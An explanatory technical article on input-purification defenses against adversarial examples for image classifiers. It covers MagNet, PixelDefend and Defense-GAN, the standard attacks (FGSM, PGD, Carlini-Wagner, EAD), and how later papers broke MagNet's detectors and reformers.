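# Projecting inputs onto generative models: MagNet, PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and related defenses against adversarial examples

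## Adversarial inputs and the idea of mapping them back to learned data

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "7" or "ostrich". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks trained on large sets of labeled pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported a weakness in these networks that their accuracy on ordinary pictures does not reveal. For every picture they tried, they found a change that a person would hardly notice but that made the network give the wrong label. They named the changed pictures adversarial examples. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, the classifier still got 51% right, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Some adversarial examples also fooled other networks,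 including networks trained on entirely different data.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, while a person still sees the right class. One family of defenses changes the input and leaves the classifier as it is. A second model, trained on clean pictures, replaces each incoming picture with a similar one that fits the patterns the model learned, and the classifier labels the replacement.

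### Measuring the change

In the formal definition that Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) give in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, the two pictures must lie close together in the feature space of a human observer. Nobody can compute that distance, so researchers use norms of the pixel change as a stand-in. Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the changed one and $\delta = x' - x$ for the difference. The general form is

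$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is the ordinary Euclidean distance, L2. As $p$ grows it approaches L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel. L0 is the number of pixels that differ.

The three norms can give very different sizes for the same change. An image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 gray pixels, usually scaled from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity change of 0.1, an L2 change of 2.8 and an L0 change of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives a change of 1 in all three norms. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argued that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and did not choose a best one. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in whichever norm the researcher picks.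 Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255, where a budget of 8 corresponds to about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

### Three standard attacks

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that is large when the network does badly on image $x$ with true label $y$. The calculus that gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight also gives its derivative with respect to each pixel. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the pixel derivatives to change the image so that the loss increases.

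The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

The attack moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. They explain why this works by starting from a linear classifier with weights $w$. If $w$ has $n$ entries of average size $m$, the attack shifts the score $w^\top x$ by $\epsilon m n$, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%.

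FGSM still fools networks, but later work has challenged the linear explanation for why it does. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out that the ordinary score $w^\top x$ also grows with the number of pixels, so adding pixels gives the attack no relative advantage. When they enlarged the digits to 200 × 200 pixels, fooling a linear classifier took a change that looked just as big as before. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also contradict the assumption that a network is linear around each input, because its output bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

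Taking several smaller steps works better. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the name projected gradient descent (PGD) for essentially the same update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

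Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the budget if a step leaves it. This projection is unrelated to the projection onto learned data discussed later. Kurakin and colleagues started from the clean image and changed each pixel by 1 out of 255 per step, taking ten steps for a budget of 8. Mądry and colleagues repeated the search from random points inside the budget. For a handful of images they ran 100,000 starts each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD is therefore a demanding test if the gradients carry useful information, but a defense can make the gradients uninformative without removing any adversarial examples.

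The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix a budget and do as much damage as they can within it, while this one looks for the smallest change that succeeds. Let $Z(x')_i$ be the network's raw score for class $i$ and $t$ the wrong class the attacker wants. The L2 version minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\big).$$

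The term $f$ is positive as long as some other class outscores $t$. The constant $c$ sets how much success matters relative to the size of the change, and the attacker finds a good value by binary search. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attacker writes $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and searches over $w$, which can take any value. Raising the confidence parameter $\kappa$ requires $t to outscore the other classes by a wider margin, which makes the change larger and the result more likely to fool other models. The attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image.

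### What the attacker knows

A defense may stop one of these attacks only because the attacker did not know about the defense. An oblivious attacker computes the attack against the classifier alone, unaware that a defense will alter the image first. A gray-box attacker knows the defense's design and training data but not its trained parameters. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and the defense, and can attack them as a single system.

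The papers use "black-box" and "white-box" inconsistently. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses "blackbox" for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but lacks the parameters of the defense. In *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), a black-box attacker also lacks access to the classifier's internals and has to train a substitute network on labels obtained by querying it. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) defines a white-box attack as one with access to the classifier's weights, so a white-box attacker may still be unaware of the defense. A claim such as "robust to white-box attacks" therefore means little unless the reader knows which parts of the system the attacker could see.

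### The rationale, and a two-dimensional example

The case for mapping inputs back to learned data rests on four premises, and the defense needs all of them:

1. Clean images lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, the data manifold.
2. An attack pushes the image off that set.
3. A model trained on clean images can bring it back, to somewhere near where it started.
4. The classifier is right about what comes back.

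A two-dimensional example shows how projection can undo an adversarial change. Suppose all clean data lie on the horizontal axis and the classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 - 5x_2)$. The input $(1, 0)$ scores 1 and gets the label "plus". Adding $(0, 0.3)$ lowers the score to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and flips the label. Projecting the changed input onto the axis sets $x_2$ to zero, which restores $(1, 0)$ and the correct label.

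If the attacker instead adds $(-1.1, 0)$, the resulting point $(-0.1, 0)$ scores −0.1 and the label flips again, but the point is already on the axis, so projection leaves it in place. The new label, "minus", is correct if the true classes change at zero. If they change at −0.5, the classifier has mislabeled a normal input, and projection can't fix that.

An attacker has good reason to prefer the vertical direction, since the boundary is 0.2 away vertically and 1 away along the axis. Classifying the clean data correctly does not rule out a boundary this close. The classifiers $\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 - 500x_2)$ agree on every point of the axis, though the second has a boundary 0.002 away from our input. Tanay and Griffin showed that, for linear classifiers in general, tilting a boundary along a direction in which the data do not vary changes no label on the data and can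 bring the boundary arbitrarily close to them. If the data vary slightly in that direction, few labels change. In one of their examples, the variance along the tilted direction was a millionth of that along the other, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle relabeled only 0.2% of the points.

With exact projection, the defense and classifier together compute $\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$, so even a white-box attacker must now move the input a distance of 1 along the axis. If the defense only halves $x_2$, the combined system is $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 - 2.5x_2)$. The old change $(0, 0.3)$ then fails because the score stays positive at 0.25, but the larger change $(0, 0.5)$ succeeds. Testing only the old change would wrongly suggest that the defense had fully repaired the classifier.

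### How well the premises hold for images

The premise that the data is low-dimensional has decent support, but estimates of the dimension vary widely. A color image at the size commonly used with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 150,528 values, while *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that the data has between 26 and 43 dimensions. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods on images of the digit 1 in MNIST, whose dimension is usually believed to be 8 to 11, and got results from about 8 to 85. On a set of face images that should have three dimensions, two for the camera and one for the light, the same methods gave between 3.5 and 26.

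Image data may also lie on several manifolds rather than one. According to *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), common image datasets fall into disconnected pieces, roughly one per class, and in most of these datasets the pieces differ in dimension. This is a problem for models of clean data that map one connected space continuously into images. The outputs of such a generator form a connected set, so if they cover several separate pieces, they must also include images that belong to none of them.

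A simple count of directions makes it plausible that attacks leave the manifold. If the data have 43 dimensions out of 150,528, a random direction has on average about 0.03% of its squared length along the data. An attacker does not choose a direction at random, but because the boundary is tilted, the shortest way across it still runs mostly off the data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, a 2019 paper, also links this tilting to leaving the image manifold. Song and colleagues propose that adversarial examples fall mainly where the training distribution has low density. Meng and Chen define adversarial examples as lying outside the set of naturally occurring inputs and count a mistake on a natural input as an ordinary test error, although an attacker could exploit either.

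Suppose the original $x$ lies exactly on the learned set, the attacker moves it a distance $\epsilon$ to $x'$, and the defense maps $x'$ back to the nearest point of the set. That point is no farther from $x'$ than $x$ is, so by the triangle inequality it lies within $2\epsilon$ of $x$, though it may not be $x$ itself. The classifier therefore has to be right on every point of the learned set within $2\epsilon$ of the original, which is a much stronger requirement than being right on test images.

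### Three ways to represent the set

This idea does not specify how to represent a manifold in a computer. The main defenses represent it in different ways, and the meaning of "projection" depends on the representation.

MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network trained to copy its input to its output. An encoder $e$ turns the image into an internal representation, and a decoder $d$ turns that back into an image. The learned set consists of the network's outputs, and projecting an image means running the network once, $x \mapsto d(e(x))$. This is fast, but it doesn't search for the nearest point in the set. Training on clean images determines only what the network does to clean images, so its behavior on other inputs depends on chance and architecture. For example, a network that copied every input perfectly, including any adversarial changes, would have a perfect training score.

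PixelDefend uses a probability density over pixels. Its model, PixelCNN, goes through the image in reading order and predicts each value from those before it, so that $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$. There is no surface to project onto, only more and less probable images. The counterpart of projection is to look for the most probable image within a fixed L-infinity distance:

$$\max_{x^*} p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

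Too small an $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ leaves the attack in the image, and too large a one can change what the image shows.

Defense-GAN's learned set is the range of a generator, meaning every image the generator can produce. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator $G$ is trained to turn a short vector $z$ (the latent code) into an image, against a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. Defense-GAN literally projects an input $x$ onto the range of $G$ by finding the $z$ that minimizes $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$, then passes $G(z)$ to the classifier. Samangouei and colleagues expected clean images to lie close to this range and attacked ones farther away. However, the projection also alters clean images that the generator cannot reproduce.

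The generator method picks the point in the set that is closest to the input, while the density method picks the most probable point within a maximum distance of the input. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, still divide the field this way, into manifold-based and density-based purification. Purification is any step that alters an input to remove an attack before classification.

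### An early warning

Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried the autoencoder version of this idea three years before MagNet, in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They first trained an autoencoder on MNIST to turn attacked digits back into the originals and leave clean digits unchanged. This cut a convolutional network's error rate on attacked digits from 100% to 2.6%. Autoencoders trained on attacks against other networks still cut it to about 8%. Knowledge of the attack was largely unnecessary, since a denoising autoencoder trained only to remove random noise from digits cut the error rate to 9.1%.

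Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier stacked together. Because both are networks, the gradient passes through the pair, and new adversarial examples were easy to find. The average distortion needed to fool the convolutional network fell from 0.095 to 0.038 when the autoencoder was added, and the other three networks showed the same pattern. The autoencoder had therefore made the classifiers more vulnerable to an attacker who knew about it. Gu and Rigazio suggested that an autoencoder trained with no knowledge of the classification task has its own blind spots with respect to that task.

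They concluded that robustness required training the whole system at once, and proposed the Deep Contractive Network, which penalizes each layer for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. It raised the distortion needed to fool the convolutional network from 0.095 to 0.106. This gain was modest and measured against a single attack, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that many stronger attacks followed.

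## MagNet: autoencoders that reject or repair an input

In 2014, Gu and Rigazio found that putting an autoencoder in front of a classifier removes most attacks, but that the pair is easier to fool than the classifier alone if an attacker targets both at once. Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen presented MagNet in 2017. It kept the autoencoder, added a detector that can reject an image, and was meant to hide from the attacker the knowledge needed for such a joint attack. The name compares the data manifold to a magnet, which pulls in nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones.

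Meng and Chen designed MagNet as an add-on for classifiers already in use. It does not change the classifier's weights, uses only its final output, and trains only on clean images. Earlier detectors were trained on attacked images and generalized badly. One flagged many clean images when trained on slight attacks and missed slight attacks when trained on heavy ones.

Meng and Chen give two reasons why a classifier can mislabel an attacked image. The image may be far from the task's normal images, and the classifier has to label it anyway because it has no option to reject it. Or the image may be close to normal ones, but in a region where the classifier generalizes poorly. MagNet uses detectors for the distant images and a reformer for the close ones. It rejects an input if any detector flags it. Otherwise, the reformer modifies the image and the classifier labels the result.

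### What counts as an attack, and as a correct answer

Write $f$ for the classifier and $g$ for the prevailing human judgment, which can also return $\bot$, meaning "this is not the kind of image the task produces". Let $N$ be the set of images that occur naturally for the task. Meng and Chen call $x$ an adversarial example if

$$f(x) \neq g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad x \notin N.$$

The second condition excludes natural images. Meng and Chen treat mistakes on these images as ordinary test errors, and argue that finding them by brute force would require collecting and labeling enormous numbers of pictures. The condition is also convenient for a defense of this kind, because projection cannot repair a wrong label on an image that is already on the manifold, and under this condition such an error never counts as a successful attack. Nobody can check membership in $N$ directly, so Meng and Chen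 approximate $N$ with two existing datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes.

In the paper's evaluation, MagNet is scored as correct on an adversarial example if it either rejects the image or labels it correctly, but rejecting a clean image counts as an error. A score of 100% on adversarial examples can therefore mean that MagNet rejected all of them.

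### Measuring distance by reconstruction error

The first type of detector passes the image $x$ through an autoencoder $ae$ and measures how much the output differs from the input:

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p.$$

An autoencoder trained on clean digits should reproduce a clean digit well and an unfamiliar image badly. Meng and Chen therefore use the reconstruction error $E(x)$ to estimate an image's distance to the manifold, and reject the image if $E(x)$ exceeds a threshold. A large $p$ in the error's $p$-norm gives more weight to the largest single-pixel error, while a small $p$ spreads the weight more evenly over all pixels. Meng and Chen found $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ sufficient.

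The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. They decide what share of clean images may be rejected, run the detector on a validation set, and take the lowest threshold that stays within that share. (Meng and Chen write "highest", which cannot be right, since raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms.) For MNIST, Meng and Chen allowed each detector to reject 0.1% of clean images. Their validation set had 5,000 digits, so the threshold depends on about five of them, the ones the autoencoder copied worst. An attacked digit will not be rejected if the autoencoder copies it better than it copied those five.

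### Comparing the classifier's answers before and after

That detector works poorly when reconstruction errors are small, so MagNet adds a second type of detector that uses the classifier. The classifier's last layer turns raw scores $l_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function. MagNet computes these probabilities for the image and for its reconstruction, giving the distributions $P = f(x)$ and $Q = f(ae(x))$. The two should be nearly the same for a clean image, but Meng and Chen observed that they can differ a lot for an attacked image, even when the image and its reconstruction look almost identical.

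They measure the disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$JSD(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

where $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{M(i)}$. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

This ran into a numerical problem. Networks often give one class a far higher raw score than the rest, and softmax then returns a probability so close to 1 that large differences in the scores disappear. The remedy is to divide all scores by a temperature $T > 1$ first:

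$$\mathrm{softmax}(l)_i = \frac{\exp(l_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j / T)}.$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the winning class's logit is 20 higher than the other's on the input and 12 higher on the reconstruction. At $T = 1$ the winner's probability is above 99.999% in both cases, and the divergence is about 0.000002. At $T = 10$ its probability is 88% on the input and 77% on the reconstruction, and the divergence is about 0.011, some 5,000 times as large. Meng and Chen found that low temperatures work better against low-confidence attacks and high temperatures against high-confidence attacks, so they used two detectors, one at $T = 10$ and one at $T = 40$.

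### The reformer

The reformer is also an autoencoder, and it replaces $x$ with $ae(x)$. A good reformer should barely change a clean image and should move an attacked one toward the clean data. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise instead, which might also disrupt an attack, but noise alters clean and attacked images equally. The classifier is not trained on reformed images.

These autoencoders are tiny. The MNIST reformer has three filters in each hidden layer and shrinks the image to half its width and height in the middle, so it has to discard some detail. The CIFAR-10 version also has three filters per hidden layer but doesn't shrink the image. Its hidden layers hold as many numbers as the image itself, so it could copy the whole input, including the attack. The main safeguard against this is its training, in which Meng and Chen added a little random noise to each image and trained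 the network to reconstruct the noiseless original.

### Results against an attacker unaware of MagNet

Meng and Chen first tested oblivious attacks, using the untargeted version of each because causing any wrong label is easier than causing a specific one. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With MagNet, accuracy on the same attacked images was 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. The L0 version of the attack, which changes few pixels, was somewhat more effective against MagNet, with accuracy at 92.0% on MNIST and 77.5% on CIFAR-10.

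Some of the other figures are less impressive than they look. In six of the ten MNIST tests, the attacks were weak enough that the undefended classifier still got between 72% and 97% right. The FGSM budgets there were 0.005 and 0.01, while Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.25 on the same digits. On CIFAR-10, MagNet scored 100% against FGSM with a budget of 0.05 but 76.3% against a gentler iterative L2 attack, because the scoring rule counts rejected attacks as successes and heavy attacks are easier to reject.

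MagNet barely reduced accuracy on clean MNIST digits, from 99.4% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, which means 40% more errors on ordinary images, though Meng and Chen call the drop small. False alarms probably explain only part of it, since the three CIFAR-10 detectors were set to false-alarm rates of at most 0.5%, 1% and 1%. The rest would come from the reformer blurring details that the classifier needs.

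### The gap between detector and reformer

Meng and Chen raised the confidence parameter $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also makes larger changes to the image, to see which part of MagNet stops the attack. At low confidence, the attacked image stays near the manifold, and the reformer usually restores the right label. At high confidence, the reformer fails, but the image is far enough from the manifold for the detectors to reject it.

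Perturbations in a middle range are too large for MagNet to repair but too small for it to detect. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dips in this range, and Meng and Chen described the dip as a window of opportunity for the attacker. In their tests, CIFAR-10 accuracy still stayed above 80%, while MNIST accuracy stayed above 99% with no dip.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment found a much deeper drop in accuracy at intermediate confidence. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, trained MagNet themselves and ran the same L2 attack on CIFAR-10. MagNet handled 80.1% of the images at confidence 0, 50.3% at confidence 10 and 48.0% at confidence 20. Accuracy rose again to 81.4% at confidence 50 and 97.3% at confidence 80. On MNIST, accuracy was lowest at confidence 15, at 90.0%. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was weaker than the original (86.9%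 accuracy on clean images), which may explain some of the difference but hardly 30 points. An oblivious attacker who tried a few confidence settings would therefore have beaten this MagNet about half the time.

### Conceding the white-box case

MagNet offers no protection once the attacker knows its parameters. When Meng and Chen ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the reformer and the classifier together, every image fooled the pair. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which proposes a competing detector, points out that a white-box attack on MagNet needs no special technique because gradients pass through the whole defense.

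Meng and Chen argued that no defense could do much better. A defended classifier with almost no adversarial examples would have to agree with human judgment on almost every image off the manifold, and nobody knows how to build one. A heading in the slides for their talk reads "Whitebox defense is not practical".

The requirement in this argument is stricter than a defense needs. A classifier only has to be right on off-manifold images that are within the perturbation budget of a real one, and partial success is possible. The standard way to achieve it is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, and it kept 49.5% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.031, which is still far from safe.

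### Secret autoencoders as keys

Meng and Chen proposed to defend instead against a gray-box attacker, who knows everything about MagNet except its trained parameters. They took the idea from cryptography, where messages stay safe even if everyone knows how the cipher works, because an attacker would have to try an infeasible number of keys. In MagNet, the choice of autoencoder plays the role of the key. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each device, session or even image. An attacker who cannot predict the choice would have to fool all of them.

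For this to help, an attack on one autoencoder must usually fail on the others. Meng and Chen trained eight at the same time with the loss

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}(x, ae_i(x)) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}(ae_i(x), \overline{ae}(x)),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\overline{ae}(x)$ is the average of all the reconstructions. The first sum rewards accurate copying. The second rewards each autoencoder for differing from the average, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters. They trained the eight separately for three passes through the data, then for ten more with this loss and $\alpha = 0.2$.

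The push toward diversity is weaker than it seems. For squared errors, the total error of the individual reconstructions splits into the error of their average and their spread around it:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{MSE}(x, ae_i(x)) = n\,\mathrm{MSE}(x, \overline{ae}(x)) + \sum_i \mathrm{MSE}(ae_i(x), \overline{ae}(x)).$$

Putting this into the loss gives

$$L(x) = n\,\mathrm{MSE}(x, \overline{ae}(x)) + (1 - \alpha) \sum_i \mathrm{MSE}(ae_i(x), \overline{ae}(x)).$$

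With $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss still penalizes the spread, at 80% of its usual weight. The ideal solution is still eight autoencoders that all copy perfectly and therefore agree. Any diversity among the eight may have come as much from their random starting weights as from the extra term, and Meng and Chen reported no comparison with $\alpha = 0$ that would separate the two.

### What the crossed attacks measured

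Meng and Chen then attacked each of the eight autoencoders and tested each resulting set of images on all eight. They used CIFAR-10 and Carlini and Wagner's attack at confidence 0. The attack could handle only a single network, so they removed the detectors and kept only the reformer.

Accuracy was 0% or 0.1% when the defender used the autoencoder that the attacker had targeted, and between 90.5% and 94.1% with any other autoencoder. When the defender picked an autoencoder at random, accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%, the basis for the paper's claim that diversity raises accuracy from 0 to 80%.

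The random-pick figures follow directly from the others. The attacks fail on the seven autoencoders they did not target about 92.6% of the time. A random pick lands on one of those seven in seven cases out of eight, and

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 92.6\% \approx 81\%.$$

The same calculation gives the reported figure for each of the eight attacks, to the decimal. So the 81% measures how often an attacker who prepares for one of the eight autoencoders guesses wrong. With 100 autoencoders and the same failure rate, the figure would be nearly 92%, even if a single image could fool all 100.

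The comparison with cryptography fails here. Eight autoencoders amount to a three-bit key, which is far too short for a cipher. If the defender draws afresh for every submission, an attacker who sends the same image 16 times has an 88% chance of meeting the targeted autoencoder at least once. More autoencoders would fix that, but one image may well fool many of them, whereas a cipher's key does not unlock messages encrypted with all the other keys. Meng and Chen said that the attacker would have to fool the whole collection, but they did not test an attack that tried to. They also tested at confidence 0, where an adversarial image only just crosses the boundary and is therefore least likely to fool other autoencoders. They chose this setting because the detectors, which were left out of the test, would have caught high-confidence attacks, but that omits the middle range, where both parts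 of MagNet are weak.

Abdelnabi and Fritz later ran the experiment missing from MagNet's evaluation, an attack on all the models at once, on a related system. They trained four CIFAR-10 classifiers with a penalty on attacks that transferred between them, intending to give each user one at random. A PGD attack on one classifier reduced its accuracy to zero but left the other three between 88.8% and 95.8%, much like MagNet's crossed attacks. Attacking the averaged output of all four reduced every classifier's accuracy to 0.1% or below. They presented this as a limit of their scheme, which depends on the attacker never obtaining the full set.

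Even a test aimed at the full set can overstate its robustness. Suppose one classifier changes its label when the input moves 0.9 to the left, and another when it moves 0.9 upward. With an L2 budget of 1, either move fools a random pick between them half the time. An attack that follows the average of the two gradients moves diagonally, covers only 0.71 in each direction, and fools neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that PGD on the average loss can fail in this way. They built an attack that works through the members one at a time and keeps a change only if average accuracy does not rise. They tested it on pairs of adversarially trained networks that had looked about 15 points more robust than a single network. Under the new attack, the pairs were less robust than the single network.

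### Carlini and Wagner's reply

A gray-box attacker who knows the architecture and training procedure can train their own autoencoders and does not need the defender's. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already attacked other detectors this way, by training a copy of the defense, running a white-box attack on the copy, and sending the result to the original. They considered this test worth running only where an oblivious attack fails and a white-box attack succeeds. The MagNet paper claimed that both conditions hold for its defense.

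Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own to serve as detectors and reformers. The defender had 16 different ones. For each image they chose a wrong class $t$ at random and looked for the smallest change that satisfied all their copies at once:

$$\text{minimize} \quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell_c(x') + d \cdot \ell_d(x').$$

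Write $h$ for the term in their original attack that stays positive as long as some other class outscores $t$. The classifier loss applies it to the output of each reformer $R_j$ and adds up the results,

$$\ell_c(x') = \sum_j h\big(R_j(x')\big),$$

and the detector loss adds up one term per detector $D_j$ with threshold $\tau_j$,

$$\ell_d(x') = \sum_j \max(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\ 0).$$

A reformer's term stops changing once class $t$ leads by $\kappa$ on that reformer's output, and a detector's term is zero once the image passes. The search therefore concentrates on the copies that the image does not yet fool. Including the detectors in the objective also removes the obstacle that had made Meng and Chen drop them from their gray-box test.

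Carlini and Wagner allowed for differences between their copies and the originals. They set $\kappa = 1$, so that the wrong class had to score clearly higher than the others. They also made their detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed the copies was more likely to pass the originals.

Over the first 1,000 test images, the attack succeeded against the defender's MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The attacks were targeted, so each success meant the classifier gave the wrong label that the attackers had chosen. The average L2 change was 37% larger than on the undefended classifier for MNIST (2.25 versus 1.64) and 50% larger for CIFAR-10 (0.45 versus 0.30). Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.45 is about 2 steps out of 255 per color value, which is too small to notice. Carlini and Wagner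 had not tuned the number of copies or the margins, and expected that tuning would make the changes smaller.

Adversarial examples that fooled 32 copies also fooled autoencoders the attackers had never seen, which was not obvious in advance. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's set of four classifiers, an attack on three left the fourth at 96.9% accuracy. But MagNet's autoencoders evidently shared weaknesses that an attack on many of them finds and an attack on a single one misses. One reason may be that every copy feeds the same classifier, which the attacker knows exactly.

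Carlini and Wagner obtained the CIFAR-10 result on their own reimplementation, which they built from the paper's description because Meng and Chen had published code only for MNIST. In the same paper, they also broke APE-GAN, a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations, with a 100% success rate. They advise anyone who claims gray-box security to attack a copy of their own defense, because attacks transferred from an undefended model are weaker.

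### An attack that did not need to know about MagNet

After this reply, MagNet could still be said to stop attackers who didn't know it was in use. In 2018, an attack that already existed at the time of the reply disproved that claim.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, had added one term to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. With $\delta = x' - x$, the elastic-net attack (EAD) minimizes

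$$c \cdot h(x') + \beta \|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2,$$

where $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives back the original attack. The new term works through an extra operation after each gradient step. The attack resets any pixel whose change is at most $\beta$ to its original value and reduces all larger changes by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a change of 0.07 disappears and a change of 0.5 becomes 0.4. What remains is a set of strong changes to the pixels that matter most, in place of a faint pattern over the whole image. Chen and colleagues found that these images fooled other networks more often than L2 attacks did.

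Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used EAD to generate adversarial images against the undefended classifiers, then passed them to MagNet. About 90% evaded the defense on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10. Under the same conditions, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack achieved at best 10% and 52%, respectively.

Measured in L2, the changes in the EAD images were about twice as large on MNIST and six times as large on CIFAR-10, so the attacks being compared were not equal in size. But MagNet's detectors are meant to catch large changes, and its MNIST detectors missed these even though they measured reconstruction error in both L1 and L2. An autoencoder can apparently copy a few strong strokes well enough to keep the error below the threshold.

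Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet, following suggestions from Meng. They added Jensen-Shannon detectors on MNIST, where the original had none, and widened the autoencoders from 3 filters to 256. The table gives the highest EAD success rate they found against each version.

| Version of MagNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| With added Jensen-Shannon detectors | 55.6% | already included |
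| With 256 filters | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| With both changes | 66.3% | already included |

The extra detectors helped. The wider autoencoders improved the defense against the L2 attack but weakened it against EAD, by 14 points on CIFAR-10. This may be because a more capable autoencoder copies its input more faithfully and so preserves more of the attack. Training the autoencoder with an absolute error instead of a squared error did not help. Hsu and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Lu's, added a detector based on the mutual information between the classifier's outputs before and after reconstruction. At confidence 15 on MNIST, it raised MagNet's accuracy against one version of EAD from 9.7% to 41.8%, but on CIFAR-10 it added at most 3 points.

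Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the defense results in the MagNet paper, even with the published training settings. Their plain L2 attack succeeded 52% of the time, while Meng and Chen had reported less than 20% at every confidence level. The original figures for oblivious attacks are therefore probably too favorable, even leaving EAD aside.

### The detector in later tests

MagNet became a standard baseline for other defenses, including Defense-GAN, and several groups tested its detector without the reformer. The results depend heavily on the dataset. *Feature Squeezing* reports that MagNet detected attacks on MNIST better than the best feature-squeezing configuration did. But *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that ran eight detectors on the same attacks, found that MagNet's detector caught an average of only 10% of attacks on CIFAR-10 while rejecting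 0.77% of clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more varied photographs, it barely distinguished the two, catching 1.2% of attacks and rejecting 0.9% of clean images.

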